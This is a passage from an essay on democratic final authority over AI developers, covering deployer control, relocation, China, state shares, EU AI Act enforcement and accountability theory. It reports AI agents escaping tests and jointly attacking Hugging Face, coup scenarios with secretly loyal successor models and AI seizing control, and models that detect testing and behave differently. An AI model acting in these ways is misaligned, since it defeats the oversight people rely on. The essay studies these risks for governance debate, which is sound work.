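In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Zexun Wang argues that the organisation deploying an AI system should have the last word on its important actions, because it knows the circumstances and has to deal with the consequences. Suppose an AI agent at an insurance company is about to send a client's documents to an outside law firm. The developer may have trained the model to be careful with private documents, but the insurer, not the developer, knows whether it has approved this firm and whether the address belongs to someone's personal account. Wang makes the same argument about an agent that changes a payment system or gives a contractor temporary access to a network.

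Under the proposal, each important action would carry a record of who was entitled to approve it, whether anyone reviewed it beforehand and what happened afterwards. The record would stay with the action even if the organisation changed its AI provider. The proposal is meant to solve a real problem. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

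By Wang's own ratings, control by deployers is better than control by developers on five of six criteria, though several of these, such as knowledge of local circumstances, naturally favour the deployer. Developers rate higher on the sixth because they can see dangerous capabilities earlier. Wang accepts that this can justify giving developers strong authority over whether to release or scale up a model, and even an emergency veto.

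That concession shows why Wang's conclusion does not settle who may halt a developer. A bank can have the final say on whether an agent makes a payment, but the company that built the agent keeps training its successor. The bank's authority also lasts only as long as it has a model to use. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost the model regardless of what they had decided about its actions.

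The Pentagon was also a deployer, and Wang's reasoning gives some support to its view that officers, rather than Anthropic, should decide how to use Claude in a particular operation. That reasoning would not entitle the Pentagon to make Anthropic train a different Claude. It is also less persuasive for surveillance or weapons than for a bank's payments, because the people most harmed by a bad decision may belong to neither organisation.

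## What could put developers beyond a democracy's reach?

So far, American AI developers have generally obeyed binding orders from the state. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 because of a letter it thought was mistaken, and it fought the Pentagon designation in court instead of ignoring it. Austin would call this obedience a habit, which could end. A developer might move abroad, or become so useful that officials no longer dared to stop it. With capable enough AI, it might even be able to resist by force. Most of the people these companies affect live outside the United States and never had any authority over them.

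### Moving abroad

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points out that AI companies can escape strict rules by moving to a country with weaker ones, or get the rules dropped by threatening to move. The threat works best against a country that depends heavily on the industry. The paper's example is Singapore, where technology made up 17.7% of the economy in 2024. A government in that position might abandon a safety law even if the companies were bluffing.

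Frontier developers are harder to move than most software companies because they need enormous data centres. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, China about 15% and everyone else about 10%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which thinks these figures probably understate China's share. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on how America's allies could build their own frontier AI, Leicht estimates that the allies would need about three million advanced chips and five to six gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Leicht warns that these numbers could be far off. But even if the true figures are half as large, few countries could host a developer that left the United States.

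The developer would also have to get its chips and model weights out of the United States, and the June letter showed how quickly the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement. A company seems more likely to build its new data centres abroad, a few at a time, until it does most of its training there. American courts could still fine the company and its directors, but they could not send marshals to shut down the data centres there.

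### Foreign rivals and published weights

A government that fully controls its own developers may still be unable to stop the technology. If Congress halted every large training run in the United States, Chinese companies could carry on. Fried quotes the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and says they publish the weights. One of these models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, comes close to the leading American models on several coding tests. The Cairo Review expects the June letter to make such models more popular abroad, because Washington can't switch them off.

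Competition also makes governments less willing to use the powers they have. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A president who holds this view is unlikely to halt a training run, even if a statute clearly allows it.

But published weights only give people a copy of one model. Training a better one still takes a large data centre, which some government can find and close. A country that halts its own developers also removes some dangers at home, such as an AI agent that escapes from a test. To halt frontier development everywhere, it would need an agreement with at least China.

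### China's arrangement

Final authority over AI developers is easier to identify in China. The Communist Party's top leaders control the government, the army and the courts, so a company that they ordered to stop training could not expect a judge to overrule them. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group's public share sale two days before trading was due to begin, and the company did not sue. The Party's leaders come close to being a sovereign in Austin's sense, but they are not democratic, because Chinese citizens can't vote them out.

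China's leading AI companies are mostly private, and The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little reason to seize them because it can already steer them. Companies must register their models with the authorities and submit to reviews of their data and security. Officials can also decide who gets scarce computing power and government contracts, or tell a company directly what they want. State-owned enterprises build computing centres and draw private companies into national projects.

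Beijing can make a company cooperate, but it can't order the company's researchers to produce the world's best model, and a takeover might drive the best researchers away. The Cairo Review therefore predicts formal seizure only if a company became both indispensable and unmanageable, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan. Before that, Beijing would probably tighten licensing, demand access to models and place party officials deeper inside the company.

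American analysts disagree about how far this control already extends. The Center for a New American Security says the party erases the boundaries between the state, the army and private business. The Cairo Review reports no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. Both could be right, since the party may be able to enlist the companies for military work even if it hasn't done so yet.

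### When the state needs the company

A government that relies on a developer for its defence may have the legal power to stop it but be unable to do so safely. Suppose hackers use AI to find flaws in software faster than people can fix them. The government would need equally capable AI to protect its networks. If only one company could supply it, an official who halted that company's next training run might leave the country exposed within months, as attackers moved on to better models.

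The Pentagon had other suppliers in 2026, so it did not depend on Anthropic to this extent. But replacing a supplier may become harder as armed forces build more of their work around one company's models. Fried adds that using several suppliers can also cause problems, because an operation that one company permits might violate another's terms.

Dependence might also lead a government to take more control. The Cairo Review lists it among the pressures that could push Washington towards nationalisation, since a state that needs a model for cyber operations or targeting will demand guaranteed access and the right to override the company. This is a fair reply to the fear that companies will end up in charge. But such a government mainly wants the power to keep the company working, and it could gain that power while becoming less and less willing to tell the company to stop.

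### Government shares in AI companies

A government that owns part of a developer loses money when it halts the developer's work. In June 2026 the news outlet NOTUS reported that senior US officials had held preliminary talks with major AI companies about taking shares in them (Reuters, *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*). The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the returns might pay for a dividend to every American household. Sam Altman had suggested the idea to Trump in 2025.

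The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. OpenAI executives wanted other large AI companies to do the same and put the shares into a public fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. The plan would probably need Congress's approval, according to Mint's *Trump administration and Anthropic did not have talks about government taking stakes*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take 50% of large AI companies and seats on their boards.

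Nothing seems to have come of these talks by early December. When TIME asked Trump in the autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", CoinGape reports. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes investments in chip makers, a steel company and mineral producers, and reports that Trump has considered buying into Nvidia. None of the companies it names as having sold the government a stake trains frontier models.

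If the government took such shares, their value could be large enough to affect its decisions. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value a 5% stake in six leading companies at about $800 billion. If an order to halt training cut their share prices by a quarter, the public would lose $200 billion on paper. Voters who received a dividend might also object to the order. Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend by about half in 2016, and his successor won office two years later after promising to restore it.

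Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News that when the government owns part of a company, it becomes a referee with a personal stake in the teams. It might go easy on that company and be harder on its competitors. Equal stakes in every developer would remove the favouritism but give officials even more reason not to halt the whole industry.

However, shares can come with legal powers. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some of the company's decisions, though its stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel came without a board seat. A golden share in an AI developer could include a veto over training runs, a power no federal official clearly has today, but the government's stake in the company would also give it a financial reason not to use that veto.

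### Could a company resist a government?

A company that meant to defy a determined government would need some way to stop officials from enforcing their orders. AI could provide one, the argument goes, if it took over AI research. Today the leading companies are only months apart. If automated research made progress many times faster, a three-month lead could be worth as much as several years of progress is now. The leading company could keep its best model to itself and use it to design weapons or break into military networks. If officials then tried to close its data centre, the company might be able to disable their systems.

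Events so far provide only weak evidence that AI agents could put developers beyond a democracy's reach. In July 2026, two OpenAI models generated more than 700 agents that worked together to break into Hugging Face, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This shows that AI agents can carry out a joint attack without human control, but a company that hosts AI models is a much easier target than an army, and OpenAI did not use the agents to resist anyone.

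Singh and Reuel mention the British East India Company, which by the nineteenth century had its own troops, governed territory and collected taxes. Yet the company gave way when Parliament took over its government of India after the rebellion of 1857. Its directors lived in Britain and held their powers under British law. The people who run AI companies are in a similar position. The police can arrest them, and a government can cut off the electricity their data centres need.

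This is a good reply as long as the police, the soldiers and the people who run the power grid don't depend on the company. It would be much less reassuring if they all used the company's AI at work, particularly if that AI had been trained to serve the company's interests when it mattered.

### Coups that need fewer people

The same technology could help a president or a general seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by a research organisation, starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can drag their feet and workers can strike. If AI systems and robots could do all these jobs, a ruler could replace the people with machines that obeyed only him. Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

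- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. The builders train them to follow both the law and the leader's orders, without settling which comes first, so in some cases they carry out illegal orders.
- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive tells the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, until one of them is controlling weapons for an army that believes it has tested them properly.
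- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or hack into the army's own machines. They may not need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

A ruler with an army of machines could still pass Austin's test of habitual obedience, which counts people who obey from fear. But the ruler would need fewer people to obey. If workers went on strike, machines could do their jobs, and if soldiers changed sides, the ruler would still have machines that can't defect. Withdrawing obedience would therefore be much less likely to bring the ruler down.

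Hart's theory would face a bigger problem, because it relies on officials who accept the rules. Such officials can refuse an unlawful order, as a general might refuse to arrest the judges. If one person controlled the machines that replaced those officials, the machines would refuse unlawful orders only if someone had trained them to. How the machines behave when the leader's orders conflict with the law would then matter more than what the constitution requires.

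Forethought's argument depends on AI surpassing the best human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking, and on robots becoming able to replace soldiers. Forethought wrote in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years. The argument also depends on the speed of progress, because slow progress would give legislatures and rival companies time to react. Forethought thinks the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead, but it still sees a serious risk with several similar companies, since the leaders of any of them could misuse their position.

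The first two routes also require governments to put AI in charge of important institutions, which they could refuse to do. An army that kept human soldiers in most of its units, and bought its machines from several companies, would be harder to capture. Forethought replies that competition between armies will push them to automate quickly and cut corners. That is plausible in a war, but less so in peacetime, when generals have good reasons to want troops who answer to them. Forethought itself believes countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough.

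If the plotters' AI had hidden goals of its own, the plotters might not stay in power for long. Forethought suggests that such an AI could help with the coup and later take control itself, leaving no human with final authority.

### People with no vote in Washington

Europeans could not vote for or against the US officials whose letter led Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. Many were alarmed at how easily it had happened. A French council that advises the government on AI called the episode "the materialization of the kill switch", according to Fried. Washington later lifted the restrictions, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to strengthen safeguards and let it see future models before release. European users got the models back, but their governments seem to have had no part in setting the terms.

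Leicht thinks some foreign governments misread the letter as a message to them. On this view, American officials were worried about cybersecurity at home, used export controls because they were the quickest tool available, and didn't seriously consider the effect on allies. That is hardly more comforting for the allies, because they could bargain with a government that wanted something from them but have little to bargain over with one that wasn't thinking about them.

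Other democracies could respond by building a frontier developer of their own. Leicht estimates this would cost roughly $500 billion over four years and thinks no single ally could manage it. The most likely partners are the European Union, Canada and Australia, while Britain, Japan and South Korea might be too worried about losing American protection to join. Leicht offers the plan partly as a serious proposal and partly to show sceptics why it would never work. Even if it succeeded, voters in each member country would share control of the developer with several other governments.

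A cheaper option is to run American technology under local management. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which has a European board and staff, and data centres in Europe. This arrangement may protect data and keep a service running during a dispute, but it does not give Europeans authority over the American companies that train the models. Washington could still order those companies to stop supplying Europeans.

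### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has legal power over American developers that sell in its market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, may "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, according to the Commission's *Article 93*. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, so the Commission's decision is not final.

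These powers have been in force since August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

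So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. ECO reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information.

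The case may show how much of a developer's internal work the Act covers. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). If the Commission loses that argument, it will have little say over what American companies do before they release a model.

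The Commission also has limited capacity to evaluate models itself. The unit that does this had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). And enforcement could provoke the US government. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

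Using its full powers, the Commission could withdraw an American model from Europe, but it could not make the developer keep supplying one. A developer that found the rules too costly could leave the European market and continue training in Texas. Losing so many customers would be a strong reason to comply, but a country with a smaller market that passed the same law would have much less leverage.

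## What does democracy require of whoever has the final say?

Suppose a government office had the final say over whether an AI developer could train a new model. In a democracy, anyone with that much power should have to answer for it. But if the office answered to a court that could overrule it, the court would have the final say. If it answered to nobody, it would have the final say but would not be democratic. So final authority and democracy seem incompatible.

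Whoever has the final say can still answer to people who cannot overrule them. Voters, for example, can remove a president but cannot undo the president's decisions. Democracies hold whoever makes final decisions accountable through elections, laws made in advance and institutions that check one another, and each of these has drawbacks.

### Three ways out of the puzzle

Elections let officials decide first and voters judge afterwards. Officials can act quickly in an emergency, but the judgement may come too late. A developer could train several models between presidential elections. Voters also judge a government's record on AI together with its record on taxes, wars and everything else, so they may re-elect a president whose AI policy they dislike. An American president in a second term can't run again. Winning an election also doesn't show which policies the voters wanted, a problem the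 Yale political scientist Robert Dahl took up in a lecture, *The Myth of the Mandate*.

A legislature can instead pass a law that specifies who may halt a training run, on what grounds and for how long. An official acting under that law has the final say within limits set by elected representatives. But legislators have to guess what future models will do, so a narrow law will miss some dangers and a broad one may authorise almost anything. Somebody also has to decide whether the official stayed within the limits. If a court does, it has the final say on that question, which raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The court would decide only whether the official had the power to stop the run, not whether stopping it was wise.

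Institutions can also check one another in a circle, with nobody at the top. American courts can strike down a statute, but the president and the Senate choose the judges, Congress can remove both judges and presidents, and voters choose Congress. A circle needs neither a sovereign nor an endless chain of judges, though Hobbes thought one or the other was unavoidable. But it can be slow, and a training run either continues or waits while the institutions disagree. A circle also offers little protection if one party controls every institution in it, or if they all get their information from the same company.

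*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes checks from accountability. A check, such as a president's power to veto a bill, requires bodies with different interests to cooperate before a decision takes effect. Accountability comes after the decision, as when Congress impeaches a president. Fear of punishment may deter officials beforehand, but punishing them doesn't reverse what they did. If an official orders a two-week pause by mistake, the company can resume its work, so it seems reasonable to let one person give the order and explain it later. Nobody can take back a model's weights after they are published, so a democracy has more reason to require several people to agree before publication.

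### Explanation, judgement and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability strictly enough to test particular cases. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever hears the actor's account. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Without any possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself, since an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to punish it.

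Much of what companies and governments call accountability doesn't meet this definition. A company that publishes a safety report may not have to answer anyone's questions about it. A company that consults the public before a decision is only inviting participation, because nobody has yet judged what it did. OpenAI explained its September 2026 pause in public, but it decided for itself when to start training again. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models come much closer to what Bovens has in mind, because the Commission can demand answers from a company and fine it.

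Accountability is also difficult when many people contributed to a decision. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and damages another company's systems. One engineer designed the test, another ignored an alert, a manager approved the schedule and the chief executive wanted results by the end of the month. Each can blame the others. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can punish the whole organisation, which is simple but may leave the individuals unpunished. It can also hold the person at the top responsible for everything, or try to work out each person's share, which is fairer but requires much more evidence.

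The opposite problem, many eyes, arises when one actor answers to several forums with different standards. Anthropic's directors answer to shareholders who want profits, a trust that should protect the company's mission, American courts and the European Commission. A decision that pleases one may anger another, and directors can use the disagreement as an excuse.

Bovens explains that in a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to civil servants. Each group explains its actions to the group that gave it power, so voters, who come first, answer to nobody. This is easier to accept when voters have to live with the results of their choices than when much of the harm falls on people abroad.

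### The people who gave the power and the people it affects

Grant and Keohane distinguish two views of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account: whoever gave them their power (the delegation view), or whoever their decisions affect (the participation view). World Bank officials think they are accountable because they answer to the states that set up the bank, while campaigners think the bank is unaccountable because it doesn't answer to the poor people affected by its projects. Both can be right about whom the bank answers to and still disagree about what accountability requires.

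The same disagreement arises over AI. On the delegation view, the June 2026 export directive came from an accountable official, because the US Secretary of Commerce answers to the president and Congress. On the participation view, the Secretary was not accountable, having owed no explanation to the European users who lost access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's chief executive also answers to a board, but most people affected by the company's models have no part in choosing that board.

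The participation view seems fairer, but it is hard to apply to a technology that may affect everyone. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because their use would affect people far beyond its borders. By that reasoning, no single state could govern frontier AI democratically either. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, broadly accepts that the people an activity affects should control it, but adds that they are hard to identify and that states are very unlikely to let non-citizens vote. Foreign users could still have weaker rights that don't depend on a vote, such as notice before a government cuts off a model their hospitals rely on, and a body that must hear their complaints.

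The delegation view leaves open how closely an official should follow the wishes of the people who delegated the power. Grant and Keohane distinguish an agent, who should do what those people want, from a trustee, who should use their own judgement to serve the purposes of the office. A trustee may defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the office's powers and served those purposes. Whoever can halt a training run on secret evidence will have to be a trustee to some extent, because the public can't have a view on evidence it hasn't seen.

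### Should experts have the final say?

When a technology is complex and dangerous, people are tempted to leave decisions about it to those who understand it. Dahl had worried about this since the start of the nuclear age. In 1953 he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted by the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, 2016). He gave his fullest answer in a book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), and in a lecture based on it, published the same year as *Las armas nucleares*.

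Dahl uses the term "guardianship" for the alternative to democracy, in which a small group with superior knowledge and virtue rules. Plato gave the classic defence of it in the *Republic*. Dahl thinks the case for guardians is nowhere stronger than in nuclear weapons policy, since few decisions are so complex and none could harm so many people. But the guardians would need to understand what is morally right as well as how the technology works, and to want the public good more than their own.

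The best case for guardianship over frontier AI starts from irreversible mistakes. Democracies are good at correcting errors, but that is little help if the first error is catastrophic. Most voters can't judge whether a test shows that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they have little reason to learn, because one vote almost never decides an election. Politicians may worry more about jobs and share prices before the next election than about a small chance of disaster in ten years. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, adds that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others, and rejects Dahl's claim that ordinary people know as much about moral truth as any elite. Dahl admits that dictators' abuse of the idea of guardianship doesn't refute it, since democracy would also look bad if judged by its worst examples.

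His main reply is that technical knowledge does not settle questions of value. Nuclear planners had to decide whether to threaten a war they thought it would be wrong to fight, which targets were permissible, and whether to retaliate after an attack when retaliation would only kill more innocent people. A physicist has no special ability to answer these questions, and may be used to avoiding them. An AI researcher might estimate that a model would speed up medical research by several years and carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. The estimate would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether to accept the risk, or whether people who never agreed to it should have to bear it.

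Dahl also cites a psychological experiment as evidence that expertise offers little protection against inconsistent choices about risk. The experimenters asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most chose the certain rescue. When the experimenters described the same options differently, most chose the gamble, and sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones.

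Experts make practical mistakes too. The United States began fitting missiles with several independently targeted warheads, and the Soviet Union did the same, as critics had predicted, which made arms control harder. In 1982 the American centre responsible for warning of a missile attack still had no reliable emergency power supply. These examples weaken the claim that experts are good enough to govern without supervision, though they don't show that ordinary voters would have done better.

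The most important part of Dahl's argument is the difference between delegating authority and giving it away. A democracy can delegate a great deal to experts and take it back later, as when a legislature changes a central bank's mandate. Under guardianship, people lose the right to take authority back and can regain it only by revolution. Dahl thinks this is too dangerous because he considers an imperfect dictatorship far worse than an imperfect democracy.

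This answers most of the case for guardianship, because a legislature can give experts a strong veto over training runs without making them guardians. But it helps less with irreversible decisions. If an expert board with delegated authority approves the release of a model's weights, the voters can dismiss the board but can't recover the weights, so for that decision delegating the authority had the same effect as giving it away. Dahl's argument also applies to company executives. Their engineers may know more about AI than any regulator, but that doesn't entitle the executives to choose how much risk everyone else should take.

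### Power that people can challenge

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks unchecked power is objectionable even if nobody misuses it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but he is still unfree because the master could change his mind. Pettit calls this domination. He thinks citizens avoid it only if they can effectively challenge what the powerful do, through institutions such as courts and ombudsmen. By this standard, a well-meaning developer would still dominate the public if nobody outside the company could contest its decisions.

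*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) applies this idea to AI companies. They argue that people need to be able to organise, because few individuals have the time or money to take on a large company. Power has to be separated so that the company doesn't judge complaints against itself, and critics need information from sources the company doesn't control. The argument extends to governments, since an agency that both orders a halt and hears the appeal is judging its own case. Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes that an authority independent of the executive supervise governments' own use of AI, an idea borrowed from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen.

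Anthropic once invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. Exercises like this can improve a model, but Cohen and Suzor warn that companies usually keep control of the agenda. Participants may get to discuss how a chatbot should talk about politics, but not whether the company should train a more powerful one.

Pettit's standard may be too demanding. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to remove every possibility of domination, and prefers to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. His approach seems right for an official who has to stop a dangerous training run within minutes. A right to challenge the order beforehand would defeat its purpose, but a prompt hearing afterwards would still make abuse less likely.

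### Who authorised the laboratories?

Rules about safety tests and withdrawals assume that companies may build very powerful AI. Lazar argues that those who hold power need a good purpose, fair procedures, and the authority to use that power at all. Even if a laboratory developed a model that cured diseases and tested it carefully, we could still ask who gave the laboratory the right to change everyone's lives so much.

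In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former adviser to President Biden, ask this question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that matches or exceeds the median human at every cognitive task. They argue that a few people at a few companies are choosing to pursue AGI, and that this is plainly undemocratic. In their view, public debate has concentrated on guardrails, but a democracy should first decide whether it wants the technology. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can decline to develop something. They also doubt that companies can fix the problem by asking for public input, because the companies would still decide which questions are open.

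One objection is that free societies don't normally require permission to invent things. Nobody voted on the personal computer or the internet, and requiring public approval for every invention would probably have left us with fewer useful ones. Congress has not used its power to ban the pursuit of AGI, but this does not necessarily mean it consents. Hart's point about tacit commands applies here, since legislators may leave something alone because they are divided, badly informed or busy. The comparison with past inventions is more persuasive for ordinary AI models than for a system that its own developers say could transform society or threaten human survival. A developer who believes this can hardly claim that the decision to build it is a private matter.

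Public authorisation need not involve the public in technical details, as Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in reply to the worry that democratic control would stifle innovation. A legislature could decide whether companies may try to build systems above some level of danger, and leave engineers to decide how. But it would have to be able to refuse. If companies had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars, legislators who thought a refusal would cause a recession would be ratifying a choice someone else had made.

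### Can people oversee what they don't understand?

All these forms of oversight assume that people can tell whether those they oversee have done a good job. Tony Rost, who directs an institute that studies the governance of superintelligence, calls this assumption cognitive comparability in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). He thinks political theory has relied on it without noticing, because the governors and the governed have always been human. Citizens can't accept an official's reasons, judge the official's record or contest a decision unless they can understand enough of what is going on.

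Rost tests this by imagining an AI far more capable than any human institution, with a limited role in government, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Humans must renew its powers regularly and can override it, though the right to override is of little use if nobody can tell when to use it. Rost concludes that even if the AI sincerely tries to do its job, the arrangement has structural failures on four of six tests, including legitimacy and freedom from domination.

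Overseers can manage a smaller gap in understanding, as they already do with human experts. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is near its target, question the bankers with help from their own economists, and change who runs the bank. If the bankers explain themselves badly, the other controls still work. Rost argues that with a vastly more capable AI, these controls would all fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the AI has done.

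Other cases suggest that overseers don't always need to understand the work as well as the people they oversee. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can count centrifuges and measure uranium without being as skilled as the scientists who run the plant. The US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device because it harms patients, even if the agency's staff can't explain every calculation the device makes. In a follow-up paper that compares existing forms of AI oversight, Rost accepts that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works.

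Knowing when to order it is harder. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, so there is no AI equivalent of counting centrifuges. Rost also cites evidence that frontier models can tell with close to 80% accuracy when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently. An inspector with complete access to such a model might still not know what it would do after release.

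One response is to put the burden of proof on the developer, as medicines law does with drug companies. If the overseers couldn't tell whether a training run was safe, they would refuse permission. This would block some harmless models, and the developer's evidence might be too difficult to check, but the developer would no longer benefit from the overseers' ignorance.

A critic could say that Rost's conclusion is circular, because the tests require human understanding and the imagined AI is defined as beyond it. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so not everything fails them. That is true, but it doesn't show that a superintelligent AI could ever pass. The argument is also mainly about AI systems that govern, whereas today's developers have human managers who can explain their decisions to other people. Officials often lack staff, time and access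 to the models, but governments can address all three. If a model were beyond human understanding, its developer's executives wouldn't understand it either, so they would have no better claim than the regulator to decide that it was safe.

### A checklist

An arrangement that gives someone the last word over an AI developer should have at least these features:

- A named decision-maker. People should know which office gave the order or refused to give it, so that nobody can hide behind a committee.
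- A standard set in advance. A legislature should approve the grounds for a halt before anyone knows which company it will affect. The standard can leave room for judgement, but not for punishing a critic.
- Disclosure. The decision-maker should publish reasons. If some evidence has to stay secret, an independent body with the right to ask questions should see it.
- Timely independent review. For a halted training run, this probably means days rather than months. For a step that nobody can reverse, the review should come first.
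- Power to reverse or remove. Someone else should be able to cancel the decision or, if it really has to be final, dismiss the person who made it.

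## Which arrangements have been proposed, and where does each put the last word?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would let an official halt an AI model. The newest arrangement in use was a set of promises six companies had made to the White House to supervise themselves. Other proposals would give the last word to a supervisor inside each company, a cabinet secretary, a federal judge or Congress.

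### Promises made at the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the Trump administration's term for AI. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chip maker Nvidia signed it with the president on September 29. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They should also prevent it from hacking into other systems.
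2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

On December 3 the White House announced dates for these steps, according to Reuters. By December 31, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for the controls and will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

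The Accord's controls apply during training, so they cover work that most existing laws miss. But the Accord sets no threshold for halting a training run, and nobody outside the company can order a halt. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them. At Meta and SpaceX, the committee's members would owe their seats to the chief executive they were checking. The companies also write their own minimum standards. The Accord provides some independent review but very little else on the checklist of what democratic control requires.

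President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, disagreed, arguing in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that voluntary rules are hard to keep up because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind. History supports Schiff, since the similar promises President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023 were still voluntary three years later. Under the Accord, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

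The law firm also sees a risk under competition law, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If rivals agreed among themselves to pause training, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement. A statute could require the same pause without that problem. The Accord's advantage is speed, since the companies should have auditors about three months after signing, while a regulator that Congress created now might need a year or two to start work.

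### A test with secret rules

A different weakness of the voluntary testing programme under Executive Order 14409 is that the public can't read its rules. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish them when it discussed a draft with companies on August 4. Only companies that might take part would know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

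On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked the president to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, how the process was structured and how it worked. They also worried that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers, and that Congress could not sensibly write a law on the subject without seeing it.

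Keeping some test questions secret is reasonable because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them. That doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision or what a company can do if it disagrees. A company formally keeps the last word because it can refuse to take part, but secret rules make any informal pressure harder to detect.

### A person who can say no

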